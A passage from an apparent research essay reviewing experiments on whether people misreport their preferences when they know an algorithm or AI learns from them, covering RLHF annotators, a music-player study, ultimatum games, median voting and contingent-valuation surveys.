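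The method also loses some performance. The paper's upper limit on this loss has two parts. The first comes from the difference between the median labeler and the average one, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from limited data and grows with the number of labelers, even if they all want the same thing. If a designer doubles the number of labelers, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. With only one labeler, the limit matches those for ordinary methods. Actual losses may be much smaller than the limit.

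I would trust the first part less than the second.

 

The gap shrinks only if the median labeler wants roughly what the average labeler wants, and a minority with strong preferences can prevent that. Suppose the labelers are students, and 80% of them lose 1 unit each when the chatbot mentions Pell Grants while the other 20% gain 10 each. The average student gains 1.2 units, but the median student is against mentioning the grants, and recruiting more students in the same proportions won't change that.

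### Whether annotators do this

No published study seems to have measured how often real annotators misreport to steer a model, and paid annotators may have little reason to, since many aren't hired to express their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the designers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, who wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. The designers screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them, with 75% as a soft cutoff. Annotators screened this way have a reason to guess what the designers want, but they do it to get or keep the work rather than to change what the model does.

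Annotators' labels can also be unreliable when no one is being strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for the one she had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they confidently explained choices they had never made. People who can't keep track of their own choices may still try to steer a model, but an experimenter would need a lot of data to detect it.

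### Mean and median in the laboratory

Voting games offer better evidence, because the players care about the result and the experimenter knows what they want. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 participants, mainly students in Karlsruhe, vote in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. They assigned each participant an ideal division and paid more the closer the group's result came to it, up to €2 a round. Because the ideal was assigned, a vote that differed from it could not reflect an aspiration or weak will.

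Twelve groups used the mean of the votes and twelve used a version of the median. Each group voted on three sets of ideals, first for five rounds in which participants knew only their own ideals and then for three in which they knew everyone's. The groups cast 2,880 votes, half under each rule.

An ordinary median doesn't work with three projects, because the medians may not add up to the budget. If three voters each split a budget of 100 evenly between a different pair of projects, the median is 50 for every project and the total is 150. Puppe and Rollmann therefore scaled the medians to add up to 100, but this let some participants gain by voting insincerely. In one set of ideals, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get exactly that by voting for 35, 35 and 30, provided the others were sincere. None of the participants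 in such a position worked out how to do this. In 18 of the 20 roles, a sincere vote was part of the most natural equilibrium.

Under the mean, 6.2% of votes were sincere, compared with 19.0% under the scaled median. Votes under the mean were also further from the participants' ideals, and more than a third of them exactly matched the equilibrium strategy. For almost every role, that strategy was to put all the money on one project or, in one case, to split it between two.

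Participants learned to exaggerate with practice. In the rounds where they knew only their own ideals, the share of sincere votes under the mean fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. These figures exclude one role for which a sincere vote was also the strategic choice. Participants saw the result and their payoff after every round. Annotators seldom get such quick feedback on how their labels affect a model, so they would probably be slower to learn to exaggerate, if they learned at all.

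The payment formula and the participants' ideals were the same under both rules, so the stakes did not change. The rules differed in whether a false vote could bring the result closer to a participant's ideal. Switching rules, unlike raising the weight on a report, can change the benefit of lying without changing the stakes, which helps separate the effect of strategy from that of more careful thought. Participants earned slightly more under the scaled median, averaging about 39 cents a round against 33 under the mean.

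Yet 81% of votes under the scaled median were insincere, even though lying rarely helped. The loophole can't explain this, since nobody used it. Puppe and Rollmann note that an earlier experiment by Block (2014) found similar behavior with only two projects, where the ordinary median works and is fully strategyproof. Many of the insincere votes did not hurt the people who cast them. About 60% of all votes under the scaled median, sincere or not, were the best a participant could do if the others were sincere. Like Ana, who can say 60 or 100 without changing the median, most participants had several equally good votes, and they often chose a false one. Some said afterward that they had misreported to irritate the others.

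A gap that remains under a strategyproof rule may therefore still come from insincere reports. Such a rule removes the gain from lying, but it doesn't give people a reason to tell the truth when their report makes no difference. In the rounds where everyone's ideals were known, participants whose ideals put them in the pivotal position were sincere 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. This is the opposite of what the first premise predicts, but it makes sense under the median rule, because a pivotal participant who misreported risked moving the result away from her own ideal, while one who couldn't change the result lost nothing by misreporting.

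## Experiments with people who know an algorithm is learning from them

The students in Puppe and Rollmann's voting games knew the rule that turned their votes into a result, and the researchers knew what each student wanted. People who use recommendation algorithms or help train AI models usually have to guess how the system learns, and no one has an independent record of their tastes. Experimenters can still change only what these people believe about a system and see whether they behave differently.

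### The music player

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether real users are strategic in the sense of their model. Participants listened in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead in it. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

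Before the first session, a warm-up, half of the participants read that an algorithm for discovering music would learn their preferences and that they would later give feedback on songs it recommended. The other half read that the study was about what music people like in general. After the warm-up, the researchers divided everyone again into three groups, making six combinations in all. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the third read nothing about how the algorithm worked. Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was far from the average, which left 657.

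Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, clicked controls such as pause 6.9 more times, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more information, even though this meant hearing less of the ones they enjoyed.

The messages about how the algorithm learned also had a large effect. People who read that likes mattered gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, while people who read that listening time mattered gave 6.4. The group without a message fell in between, roughly three away from each. The message about listening time did not mention likes, so the drop suggests that people initially believed music services learn from likes and then changed their minds. Listening behavior changed less. People who thought listening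 time counted varied it a little more from song to song, as they would if they played favorites longer and cut the rest short. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Participants in any experiment may do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues reply that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing, and that the promise of recommendations affected clicks on controls nobody had mentioned. This is good evidence that people weren't simply doing more of whatever the instructions named, but weaker evidence that they weren't trying to help the researchers. Someone who hears that a study is testing a music-discovery algorithm may give it more feedback out of politeness, even if she doesn't care what it recommends.

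### A missing interaction

A user who plans ahead should care which signals an algorithm reads only if the algorithm will do something for her. In the formula *kw*/*c* for a user who wants as much as possible, the weight *w* on her report makes no difference when *k*, the value she puts on the outcome, is zero. The message about likes should therefore have mainly affected people who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues looked for this interaction and found no strong evidence of it on any of their measures.

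They suggest that participants relied on their experience with other services. If people already believe that likes are the best way to shape recommendations, they will use more likes when promised recommendations, whatever the instructions say about listening time. This would explain why the promise had a similar effect in all three groups, but not why the message about likes worked on people with nothing to gain. Those people may have wanted to help the researchers, carried over a habit from Spotify, or cared a little about what the study would conclude about popular taste.

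The experiment could also have missed a real interaction. The message about likes added 2.9 likes and dislikes on average, with a standard error of 0.7. Comparing its effect between the two halves of the sample roughly doubles the standard error, to 1.4, so the two effects would have to differ by nearly three to be statistically significant. If the message had added four likes and dislikes among people who expected recommendations and two among the rest, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. The statistical model also measures effects on these counts as percentages, so it would show no interaction if the message raised feedback by 30% in both halves, even though people who expected recommendations gave more feedback to begin with and so would have added more.

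Frequent users of music services reacted more strongly to the promise of recommendations. People who used a music service more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for everyone else. They also made 9.8 more clicks on the other controls, compared with 0.1 more. Only the difference in likes and dislikes was significant at the 5% level. Cen and colleagues interpret the stronger reaction as a sign of strategy, because people who listen more have more to gain from good recommendations. This comparison replaced a planned one between TikTok users and non-users, which they could not make because they left the TikTok question out of the survey by mistake.

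Frequent users had higher stakes in the sense used here, because they probably cared more about the result, although their likes had no more effect on the algorithm than anyone else's. They also knew this kind of software better, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Frequent users responded more to only one of the two messages about how the algorithm learned. When people read that listening time mattered, infrequent users cut their likes and dislikes by 4.9 and frequent users by only 2.3, although that difference was not significant either.

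### Clear feedback and false feedback

People can click "like" more often without misreporting their opinions. Suppose a listener hears twelve songs, loves two, hates two and has a mild opinion of the other eight. If little depends on her feedback, she may rate only the four she feels strongly about. If she expects recommendations based on it, she may sincerely rate all twelve, which triples her count. Cen and colleagues did not separately ask participants for their opinion of each song when the answer had no consequences, so their counts show that people change their feedback when more depends on it, but not that anyone misreported.

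Some participants said they did misreport their preferences. After the sessions, the researchers asked whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a like to hear similar bands, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." Another sometimes enjoyed a song but withheld the like to avoid a feed full of similar artists. A third gave likes to YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and dislikes to ones they did, to stay unpredictable.

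Such answers were common, but their exact share is uncertain. Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of participants clearly strategize on the platforms they use and 28% do not, with the other answers unclear. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation of the 47% figure was 19 percentage points. Their definition of strategizing also covers anyone who changes their behavior because of its effect on later recommendations, so a person who opens a private browsing window to look up something embarrassing can count as strategizing without giving any false feedback.

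The Blink-182 listener was misreporting strategically when she clicked "like", but she was trying to help the algorithm find music she would enjoy. Similarly, the user who wanted 60-minute workouts exaggerated to get them. Neither was competing with anyone or hiding anything.

People often exaggerate when they teach. Someone showing a gardening robot where not to drive might walk in a much wider arc around the flower bed than she would alone. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people demonstrating a task to teach it acted differently from people just doing it, and that standard algorithms for inferring goals learned better from the deliberate demonstrations. Behavior that becomes more exaggerated as people gain influence over a system can therefore give the system a more accurate picture of what they want. A test that measures only whether the exaggeration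 grows would not distinguish the helpful teacher from the employee who overstates her need for a meeting room.

Whether the exaggeration helps depends on how well the teacher understands the learner. If the music player responds to a like by looking for other bands in the same genre, a false like for Blink-182 gets the punk fan what she wants. If it looks for songs that sound like the Blink-182 song, she will hear more songs she hates.

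*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much weight an algorithm gives to each feature. These people put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can leave the firm that runs the algorithm better or worse off than if everyone understood it perfectly. The paper's user studies supported the idea that people respond to algorithms in biased ways.

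This affects any test that varies actual leverage. Suppose a designer raises the weight on users' reports from 0.2 to 0.8, but users think it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who wants as much as possible then increases her misreport, *kw*/*c*, by half, whereas an experimenter using the true weights would expect it to quadruple. He might conclude that most of the gap was sincere when users had not noticed how much their influence had grown. Cen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling participants what the algorithm would attend to, though people still brought beliefs from other services. Asking users how much they think their answers count would also help.

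### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* to test whether people respond differently when they believe they are training an AI.

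Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI partner and half from a human one. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a picture of a webcam on the screen reminded them of this in every round. They told another 103 participants nothing about training.

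The people who thought they were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the other group. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate, and whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no detectable difference.

Rejecting an offer cost very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked. If each amount was offered equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. The rate was to rise to 15% in the later session, where an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn them another 45 cents in the round that counted. Rejecting unfair offers could therefore have made financial sense for a selfish participant.

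Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether personal benefit mattered. One group of 127 people trained an AI that they would meet again, as before. A group of 107 trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a control group of 101 trained nothing. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group did, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations respectively. They also accepted fewer fair offers, mostly because they rejected $4 offers more often. The two training groups did not differ significantly, but a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation would still fit the data, so personal benefit may have mattered a little.

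*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments and again found that people changed their choices whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would face the AI they trained. These participants rejected unfair offers at about the same rate as the other training groups.

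That result is hard to explain as steering. Rejecting a bad offer can improve later offers for the participant or for other people who will meet the AI. When nobody in the study will meet it, turning down money helps no one there, so rejections should have fallen if participants were steering. Perhaps they imagined that the AI would be used elsewhere. Or perhaps being reminded in every round that an AI was learning from them made people think about how they ought to behave, or made it satisfying to take a stand against a bad offer.

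In the university's account, Wouter Kool points out that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives and says people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, a follow-up with three more experiments, examines whether the change is intuitive or deliberate. Participants also did not know how the AI would learn, so anyone who wanted to steer it had to guess. Treiman and colleagues note that it could have been learning to make fair offers, to earn as much as possible for itself or to leave participants with as little as possible.

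The people who trained an AI may not have been misreporting, either. Treiman and colleagues treat the control group's choices as the baseline and the training group's as a departure from it, which makes sense if the aim is to predict what people will accept. But a person can think a $2 offer is unfair and still take the money. If she rejects it to train an AI, her choice may show how she thinks an AI should divide money better than accepting would have. A developer who wanted a fair AI might therefore prefer the training group's data.

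People may want to teach an algorithm things other than fairness. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist posts, and its account was offline within 16 hours. Most of them probably didn't want to use a racist chatbot themselves, so their messages to Tay would be poor evidence of what they wanted from an assistant.

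The change also outlasted the training. Treiman and colleagues invited participants in the 2024 experiments back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their new behavior, which the researchers interpret as the start of a habit. Experimenters who test the same people first at high leverage and then at low may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that leverage doesn't matter. Testing different people at each level, or testing low leverage first, avoids this problem.

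### When each person supplies less of the data

Most of these experiments compared people who thought an algorithm would use their choices in a certain way with people who did not. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, came closer to varying leverage by degrees, by changing how much of an algorithm's training data came from each participant. The data were participants' choices between more selfish and more generous options. People chose more selfishly as their own share of the data shrank. The researchers argue that people felt less responsible when others supplied much of the data, and that a change in incentives does not explain the result.

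Chen and Schonger's donation experiments found the opposite pattern, with people becoming more generous as their decisions became less likely to count. But those lower odds also made generosity cheaper, because people who pledged money were less likely to have to pay it. The training experiment mainly reduced people's influence over the algorithm, and with it their sense that the outcome was up to them.

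If that explanation is right, people's behavior can change with how much influence they have over what an AI learns, even when nobody is trying to steer it. They may act more as they think they should when they feel responsible for what it learns, and more as they please when they are one of many people it learns from. Chatbot users are probably closer to the second case, because a developer who trains on feedback from millions of people gives each of them almost no influence. An experiment with a hundred participants who are told that they are training an AI is closer to the first.

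### When behavior is steered too

The music player and ultimatum game experiments suggest that people also change their behavior when they know an algorithm is learning from it. The gap between what people say and what they do may then grow, shrink or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with what they say.

The scheduling assistant shows how large the error can be. Suppose it gives weight *w* to what the user says and 1 − *w* to her calendar, and she wants it to protect as many exercise hours as possible. Let *b*₀ be the hours her calendar would show if the assistant were not learning from it. If padding the calendar has the same kind of squared cost as misreporting, with *d* in place of *c*, she adds *kw*/*c* to her report, as before, and *k*(1 − *w*)/*d* to her calendar. With *s* still her sincere report, the measured gap is

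(*s* − *b*₀) + *kw*/*c* − *k*(1 − *w*)/*d*.

As *w* rises, she exaggerates more in what she says and less in her calendar, and both changes widen the gap. Suppose the sincere gap is 1.5 hours, *k*/*c* is 2 and *k*/*d* is 1.

| Weight on report | Hours added to report | Hours added to calendar | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

The gap grows by 1.8 hours, of which 1.2 come from her higher report and 0.6 from her padding the calendar less. An experimenter who attributed all of the growth to exaggerated reports would overestimate the exaggeration by half. At the lower weight, the measured gap is smaller than the sincere gap, so he might think she is more consistent than she is.

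He can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the assistant at first only watches her, then starts to act on what it has learned, giving her report a weight of one third. She adds two thirds of an hour each to her report and her calendar. The gap stays at 1.5 hours, although she is no longer sincere in either.

In the music experiment, a like is close to a report and listening time is a kind of behavior. When the stated emphasis moved from likes to listening time, people gave many fewer likes, as the formula predicts for the report. Listening times changed only slightly, so the evidence for the other half of the prediction is weaker. This may be because listening time takes more effort to fake. A false like takes one click, while pretending to enjoy a song means sitting through it. The ultimatum players, by contrast, had to give up only a few cents. Behavior that is hard to fake should be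 a better measure, so an experimenter would do better to use gym visits than calendar entries.

A record of behavior from before the system began to learn would be better still, but such records are hard to find. Cen and colleagues used the warm-up session as a baseline when they compared the messages about likes and listening time. They had no such baseline for the effect of promising recommendations, because they made the promise before the warm-up and people may already have been responding to it. They also asked everyone to treat the warm-up like a session on Spotify or Pandora, where many users may already be managing what the algorithm learns. Some participants kept several accounts, and others used private browsing to keep certain interests out of their profiles, so even an old listening history may leave out music that its owner likes.

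The same problem affects companies that test new algorithms on their users. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tries out a new recommendation algorithm and finds that people click more. These people may like the new recommendations less and be clicking more to get different ones. If so, and the platform takes the extra clicks as a sign that they prefer the new recommendations, as it normally would, it will adopt the worse algorithm.

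No published experiment seems to have measured both what people say and what they do at several levels of influence over an AI system. Cen and colleagues recorded likes and listening times, but they analyzed the two separately and varied what the algorithm took into account without setting precise weights. Their data might still allow a first look at the gap, if a researcher checked whether people listened longer to the songs they liked, and whether likes and listening times agreed less often among people who thought likes counted most. To know whether likes or listening had changed, the researcher would also need each person's opinion of the same songs, given in the belief that no algorithm would ever use it.

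## Surveys in which the answer may or may not affect the decision

Economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Clean rivers and the survival of endangered species have no market price, so researchers usually have to ask people what these things are worth to them. A typical survey question is whether the respondent would vote for a program that would add $40 to her taxes. Government agencies use the answers to weigh costs against benefits, and courts admit them as evidence of the harm done by oil spills. Companies ask similar questions about products they have not launched yet.

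A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the most she would give up for it, and people tend to state a higher figure than they turn out to pay. *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation* (Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues, 2015) cites two reviews in which stated values were about three times as high as real ones and a third that put the ratio at 1.35. Economists call this gap *hypothetical bias*. Some respondents may be answering with a purpose, rather than being careless with imaginary money as the term suggests. If a company will launch a product when enough people say they would buy it, someone who might want it later has a reason to say yes now.

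Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, think the term "hypothetical bias" has confused the subject. They call a question *consequential* if the respondent believes her answer may influence a decision she cares about. If she thinks her answer has no influence, or doesn't care about the decision, no answer serves her better than any other, and economic theory can't predict what she will say. Most experiments on hypothetical bias compared real payments with answers to questions that participants knew would affect nothing. Carson and Groves consider these experiments useless as a guide to real surveys, because few people believe that an agency would pay for a survey and then ignore it.

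### Which questions reward the truth

Carson and Groves argue that a single yes-or-no question about a public program gives respondents an incentive to answer honestly. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) prove this in *Truth in Consequentiality* under four conditions. The respondent must care about the outcome. The government must be able to make her pay if the program goes ahead. The question must concern one program, which she can only accept or reject. And an extra yes must never make the program less likely to go ahead.

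Let *U*₁ be how well off she would be with the program and its cost, and *U*₀ how well off she would be without them. Let *P* be the probability that the government adopts the program. If she votes against her real preference, her expected payoff changes by

(*P*(false vote) − *P*(true vote)) · (*U*₁ − *U*₀).

If she wants the program, the second bracket is positive, and a false no can only lower *P* or leave it unchanged, so the first bracket is negative or zero. If she doesn't want it, both signs flip. The product is never positive, so she can't gain by lying. Her influence affects only how much she would lose. She should therefore vote honestly whether her influence is large or tiny, for much the same reason that choices stay fixed in Chen and Schonger's invariance theorem.

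Other questions give her different incentives.

| Question | What she can gain by misreporting | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to one public program with a compulsory tax | Nothing | Truthful |
| Would you donate to a new public project? | The project may start, and other people may pay for it | Too high |
| Would you buy this new product? | It may reach the shops, and she can still turn it down | Too high |
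| How much would you pay for a product already on sale? | The price may fall | Too low |
| How much is this public program worth to you? | A low figure may help to stop a program that costs her more than it is worth | Zero, if she expects to pay more than it is worth to her |
| Which of these three programs do you prefer? | Her second choice may beat her last | Sometimes her second choice |

The donation case shows why the gap alone is hard to interpret. Someone who would like a new nature reserve has an incentive to overstate what she would give, so that the appeal goes ahead, and then to give less than the reserve is worth to her, because others will pay. Her true value lies somewhere between her survey answer and her donation, so a researcher who treats the donation as her true value will overestimate how much she exaggerated.

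Carson and Groves point out that market research fits the third and fourth rows. Surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products and, for existing products, to overstate shoppers' sensitivity to price. For the first row, they cite a study of a water-supply program in Rhode Island. In a survey, 48% of respondents supported the program at a cost of $250, and 46% voted for it in a binding referendum at that price. One close match can't prove the theory, but an exaggeration of the usual size would have been easy to see.

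An AI assistant's questions rarely meet the four conditions. If it asks "Would you like more time for exercise?", the question is closer to the one about a new product, because the user can say yes and later delete the sessions it schedules. The user would have much less reason to exaggerate if the assistant asked whether to buy a particular nonrefundable class at a stated price.

### A soda, a parking pass and a t-shirt

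In *Strategy and response to purchase intention questions*, Lusk, McLaughlin and Jaeger (2007) tested whether people's answers move up or down depending on what the answers will decide. They asked 128 students at Oklahoma State University for the most they would pay for a bottle of Jones Soda, a specialty brand that no local grocery store carried. One group read that the experimenter would sell it outside their classroom the following week for $1.50. A second group read that he would set the price after seeing their answers. A third read that he would use their answers to decide whether to sell it, at a fixed price of $1.50.

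The first group stated $1.27 on average, and the group whose answers would set the price stated $1.14. People answering strategically would be expected to state less in the second group, but the statistical support for the difference was mixed, with *p* below 0.10 on one test and below 0.02 on another. In the third group, they would be expected to state more than $1.27, but the average was $1.20, which was not significantly different from the first group's.

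The third group's result is only weak evidence against strategic answering, because the students had little reason to exaggerate. A student who would pay only $1.20 gains nothing from a booth that charges $1.50, and one who would pay $1.80 can support the booth by answering truthfully. Since the average was well below $1.50, many students would probably have gained nothing from the booth.

The result for price has problems too. Students whose answers would set the price rated their influence over it at 4.08 on a seven-point scale, not significantly higher than the 3.85 from those who had read that the price was fixed. Yet the group that would set the price gave lower answers. The instructions about whether the soda would be sold did change students' ratings of their influence over that decision, from 4.05 to 5.07, but had no clear effect on their answers. The other two groups had also just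 read the figure $1.50, which may have pulled their answers up. Across all three groups, though, students who thought they had more influence over the price than over the sale tended to give lower answers, with a modest correlation of −0.19.

In a second experiment, 290 students at Purdue University answered questions about either a pass for a new student parking garage or a t-shirt made of naturally colored cotton. For each product, some students were told that their answers would help set the price, and others that their answers would help decide whether to offer it. Among students told that their answers would affect whether the garage was built, 45.6% said they would buy a parking pass for $75, compared with 29.7% of those told that their answers would affect the price. For a $20 t-shirt, the figures were 22.1% and 19.1%, which did not differ significantly.

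Lusk and colleagues suggest that students had more reason to be strategic about parking because they cared more about it. On a 10-to-70 scale of interest in the product, the parking pass averaged 44 and the t-shirt 37. When the researchers combined the data for both products, the version a student read had a larger effect if she was very interested in the product, and also if she scored low on a questionnaire about honesty. The formula *kw*/*c* predicts both results, since interested students have a higher *k* and less honest ones a lower *c*. But the effect was not significant for a student with average interest and honesty. Dishonest students also may not answer an honesty questionnaire truthfully.

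A more basic problem was that students did not see their influence as the survey intended. They were asked how much influence they had over the price and over whether the product would be offered, and their answers did not differ between versions as they should have. Lusk and colleagues think this may be because the parking office and the bookstore would make the final decisions. The versions also differed in other ways. Students in the building version read that a garage might ease the parking burden and that the price of passes would not change, while students in the price version read that passes might have to cover the full cost of construction. A student who was not trying to influence the decision could therefore still prefer the building version's offer.

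### Why direction tells more than size

Despite these flaws, the design has an advantage over simply raising leverage, because it can help show why an answer changes when it starts to count. The respondent may be trying to steer the decision, or she may just be thinking harder. Thinking harder might lower her answer, but it should do so whether the answer sets a price or decides whether a product goes on sale. A strategic respondent lowers her answer when it sets the price but raises it when it decides whether the product goes on sale.

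The equation for the gap, *G* = (*s* − *b*) + *m* + *e*, shows what this gains. Suppose two groups have the same leverage, but a higher report helps people in one group and hurts people in the other. For a respondent who always wants more, or always wants less, the strategic part *m* is *kw*/*c* in the first group and −*kw*/*c* in the second. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves

2*kw*/*c*.

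If the sincere gap and *e*, the change that comes from more careful thought, each have the same average in the two groups, they cancel out. The behavior *b* also cancels, so the experimenter doesn't need to measure it. That would avoid the problem of users who pad their calendars because they know the assistant is monitoring them.

For example, an employer could ask its employees how many hours they want to exercise each week. It might tell half of them that the scheduling assistant will keep that many hours free of meetings, and the other half that the gym will use their answers to set its monthly fee, charging more if demand looks high. An employee who sincerely aspires to five hours would say five in either group. One who answers more carefully when the answer has consequences might say three in either group. One who wants protected time and a cheap gym would say seven in the first group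 and two in the second.

A third group whose answers affected nothing would show how much each version contributes to the difference. The soda experiment had one, but the parking experiment did not, so the 16-point difference in the parking experiment could come from students overstating their interest in a garage, students understating it to get a cheaper pass, or both.

The two versions must also make people think about the same things. A question about setting a price may make people think about what a soda ought to cost instead of what it is worth to them, which would lower their answers even if they weren't answering strategically. Lusk and colleagues could have reduced this risk by giving every group the same facts about prices and changing only the sentence about how the answers would be used.

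### Votes that may not bind

The proof about yes-or-no questions implies that the share of people voting yes should be the same at any positive chance that the vote counts, but may be different when the chance is zero. Economists call this the *knife-edge* result. Carson, Groves and List (2013), in *Consequentiality*, tested the theory in a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the results fit it. Carson and Groves report that, in an early version of the findings, the share voting yes was the same at every positive chance that the vote would bind and higher when the chance was zero.

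When the researchers in the same experiment linked the vote to a second decision, people answered the original question differently, although its wording concerned only the first decision. People who voted honestly when it was in their interest apparently could stop doing so when it wasn't. Carson and Groves take the change in answers as evidence that respondents do not always tell the truth and that they can recognize an obvious link between issues.

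An earlier experiment points against the knife-edge result. In *Does Realism Matter in Contingent Valuation Surveys?*, Cummings and Taylor (1998) studied how the chance of real consequences affects the accuracy of people's answers. They concluded that a small chance was not enough, and that the link between the survey and a payment had to be "rather powerful" before the answers became accurate.

Both results could be right if people differ in how much they enjoy saying yes. An *expressive motive* is the satisfaction of saying or choosing something for its own sake. Suppose a program would cost a voter $10 and is worth $4 to her, so she would lose $6 if it went ahead. Voting yes to a good cause gives her a pleasant feeling worth 30 cents. The vote binds with probability *p*, and if it does, there is a 10% chance that hers decides it. A yes therefore costs her 0.10 × *p* × $6 on average, or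 60*p* cents, so she votes yes only when *p* is below one half.

A voter who would lose $12 switches from yes to no when the chance that the vote binds reaches 25%, and one who would lose $4 switches at 75%. In a mixed group, the insincere yes votes disappear gradually as the chance rises, and a few last until the vote is nearly certain to bind. If nobody had an expressive motive, only the step from zero to a positive chance could change votes. In a large electorate, where one vote rarely decides the result, the pleasant feeling of voting yes could outweigh the expected loss even in a binding referendum.

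Whether the change is sudden or gradual, it contradicts the test's first premise. When a yes-or-no question meets the four conditions, more influence should make self-interested people more honest, as it did for the pivotal voters under the median rule.

### Tree rows in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues compared a survey with real payments for the same public good. They invited people on mailing lists connected with Laval University to vote on planting rows of trees on farmland in Quebec, and 220 took part. Each person voted yes or no on 12 projects, which varied in length, number of rows, whether the trees would line a stream or a road, and cost, from C$10 to C$75.

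Three of the four groups could end up paying. In the first, a die picked one of the 12 projects, and the chance that it went ahead equaled the share of people who had voted for it. In the second, each yes vote added a colored poker chip for that project to a bag, each no vote added a black chip, and one chip drawn from the bag decided the outcome. The third group knew that votes would determine which project, if any, went ahead, but did not know how. If a project won, everyone in the session paid the cost listed on their own form, and the researchers had the trees planted. The fourth group took an ordinary survey and could not end up paying that day, though its members, like everyone else, knew that a government agency would receive the results.

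The votes of the three paying groups did not differ significantly, even though one group didn't know the rule. People in the first paying group were willing to pay an average of C$45.05 for 600 meters of trees in three rows along a road. People in the survey group said they would pay C$59.63, 32% more.

After the votes, the researchers asked everyone how far public authorities would take their choices into account, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". In the survey group, 30 of the 55 people chose "moderately" or higher. The values of these 30 people did not differ significantly from those of the paying groups. Vossler and colleagues conclude that surveys can get truthful answers if people think they have more than a weak influence on policy.

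That conclusion relies on a small group, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still not be zero. The estimates also look more like the gradual change that Cummings and Taylor's conclusion implies than like a knife-edge between some influence and none. They imply that each step up the scale lowered the stated value of the roadside project by about C$8. At that rate, the average survey participant, who was at 3.5, would have had to reach about 5.3, beyond "strongly", for her stated value to equal the C$45 that people would really pay. Only five people in the survey group chose 5 or 6.

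Respondents weren't told how the government would collect the money if it adopted a tree-planting policy, so someone who liked trees could have overstated their value and hoped that others would pay. The people who thought the authorities were listening had the most to gain from overstating, but they stated the lowest values. They may also have expected the authorities to charge them, or they may have taken the questions more seriously. Either way, exaggeration in this survey shrank as people's sense of influence grew.

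### Who believes that the answer counts

These people reported their beliefs after voting, and those beliefs were not randomly assigned. If people who think the authorities will listen also have different tastes, comparing them with skeptics mixes the effect of belief with the effect of tastes. Herriges, Kling and colleagues (2010), in *What Are the Consequences of Consequentiality?*, addressed this problem in a survey about lakes in Iowa. They gave a randomly chosen part of the sample information suggesting that the answers would affect policy, and used this to separate the effect of belief from other differences between people. The results support the knife-edge, because the values people stated had the same distribution at every level of belief above the lowest, while those who thought the survey irrelevant stated different values.

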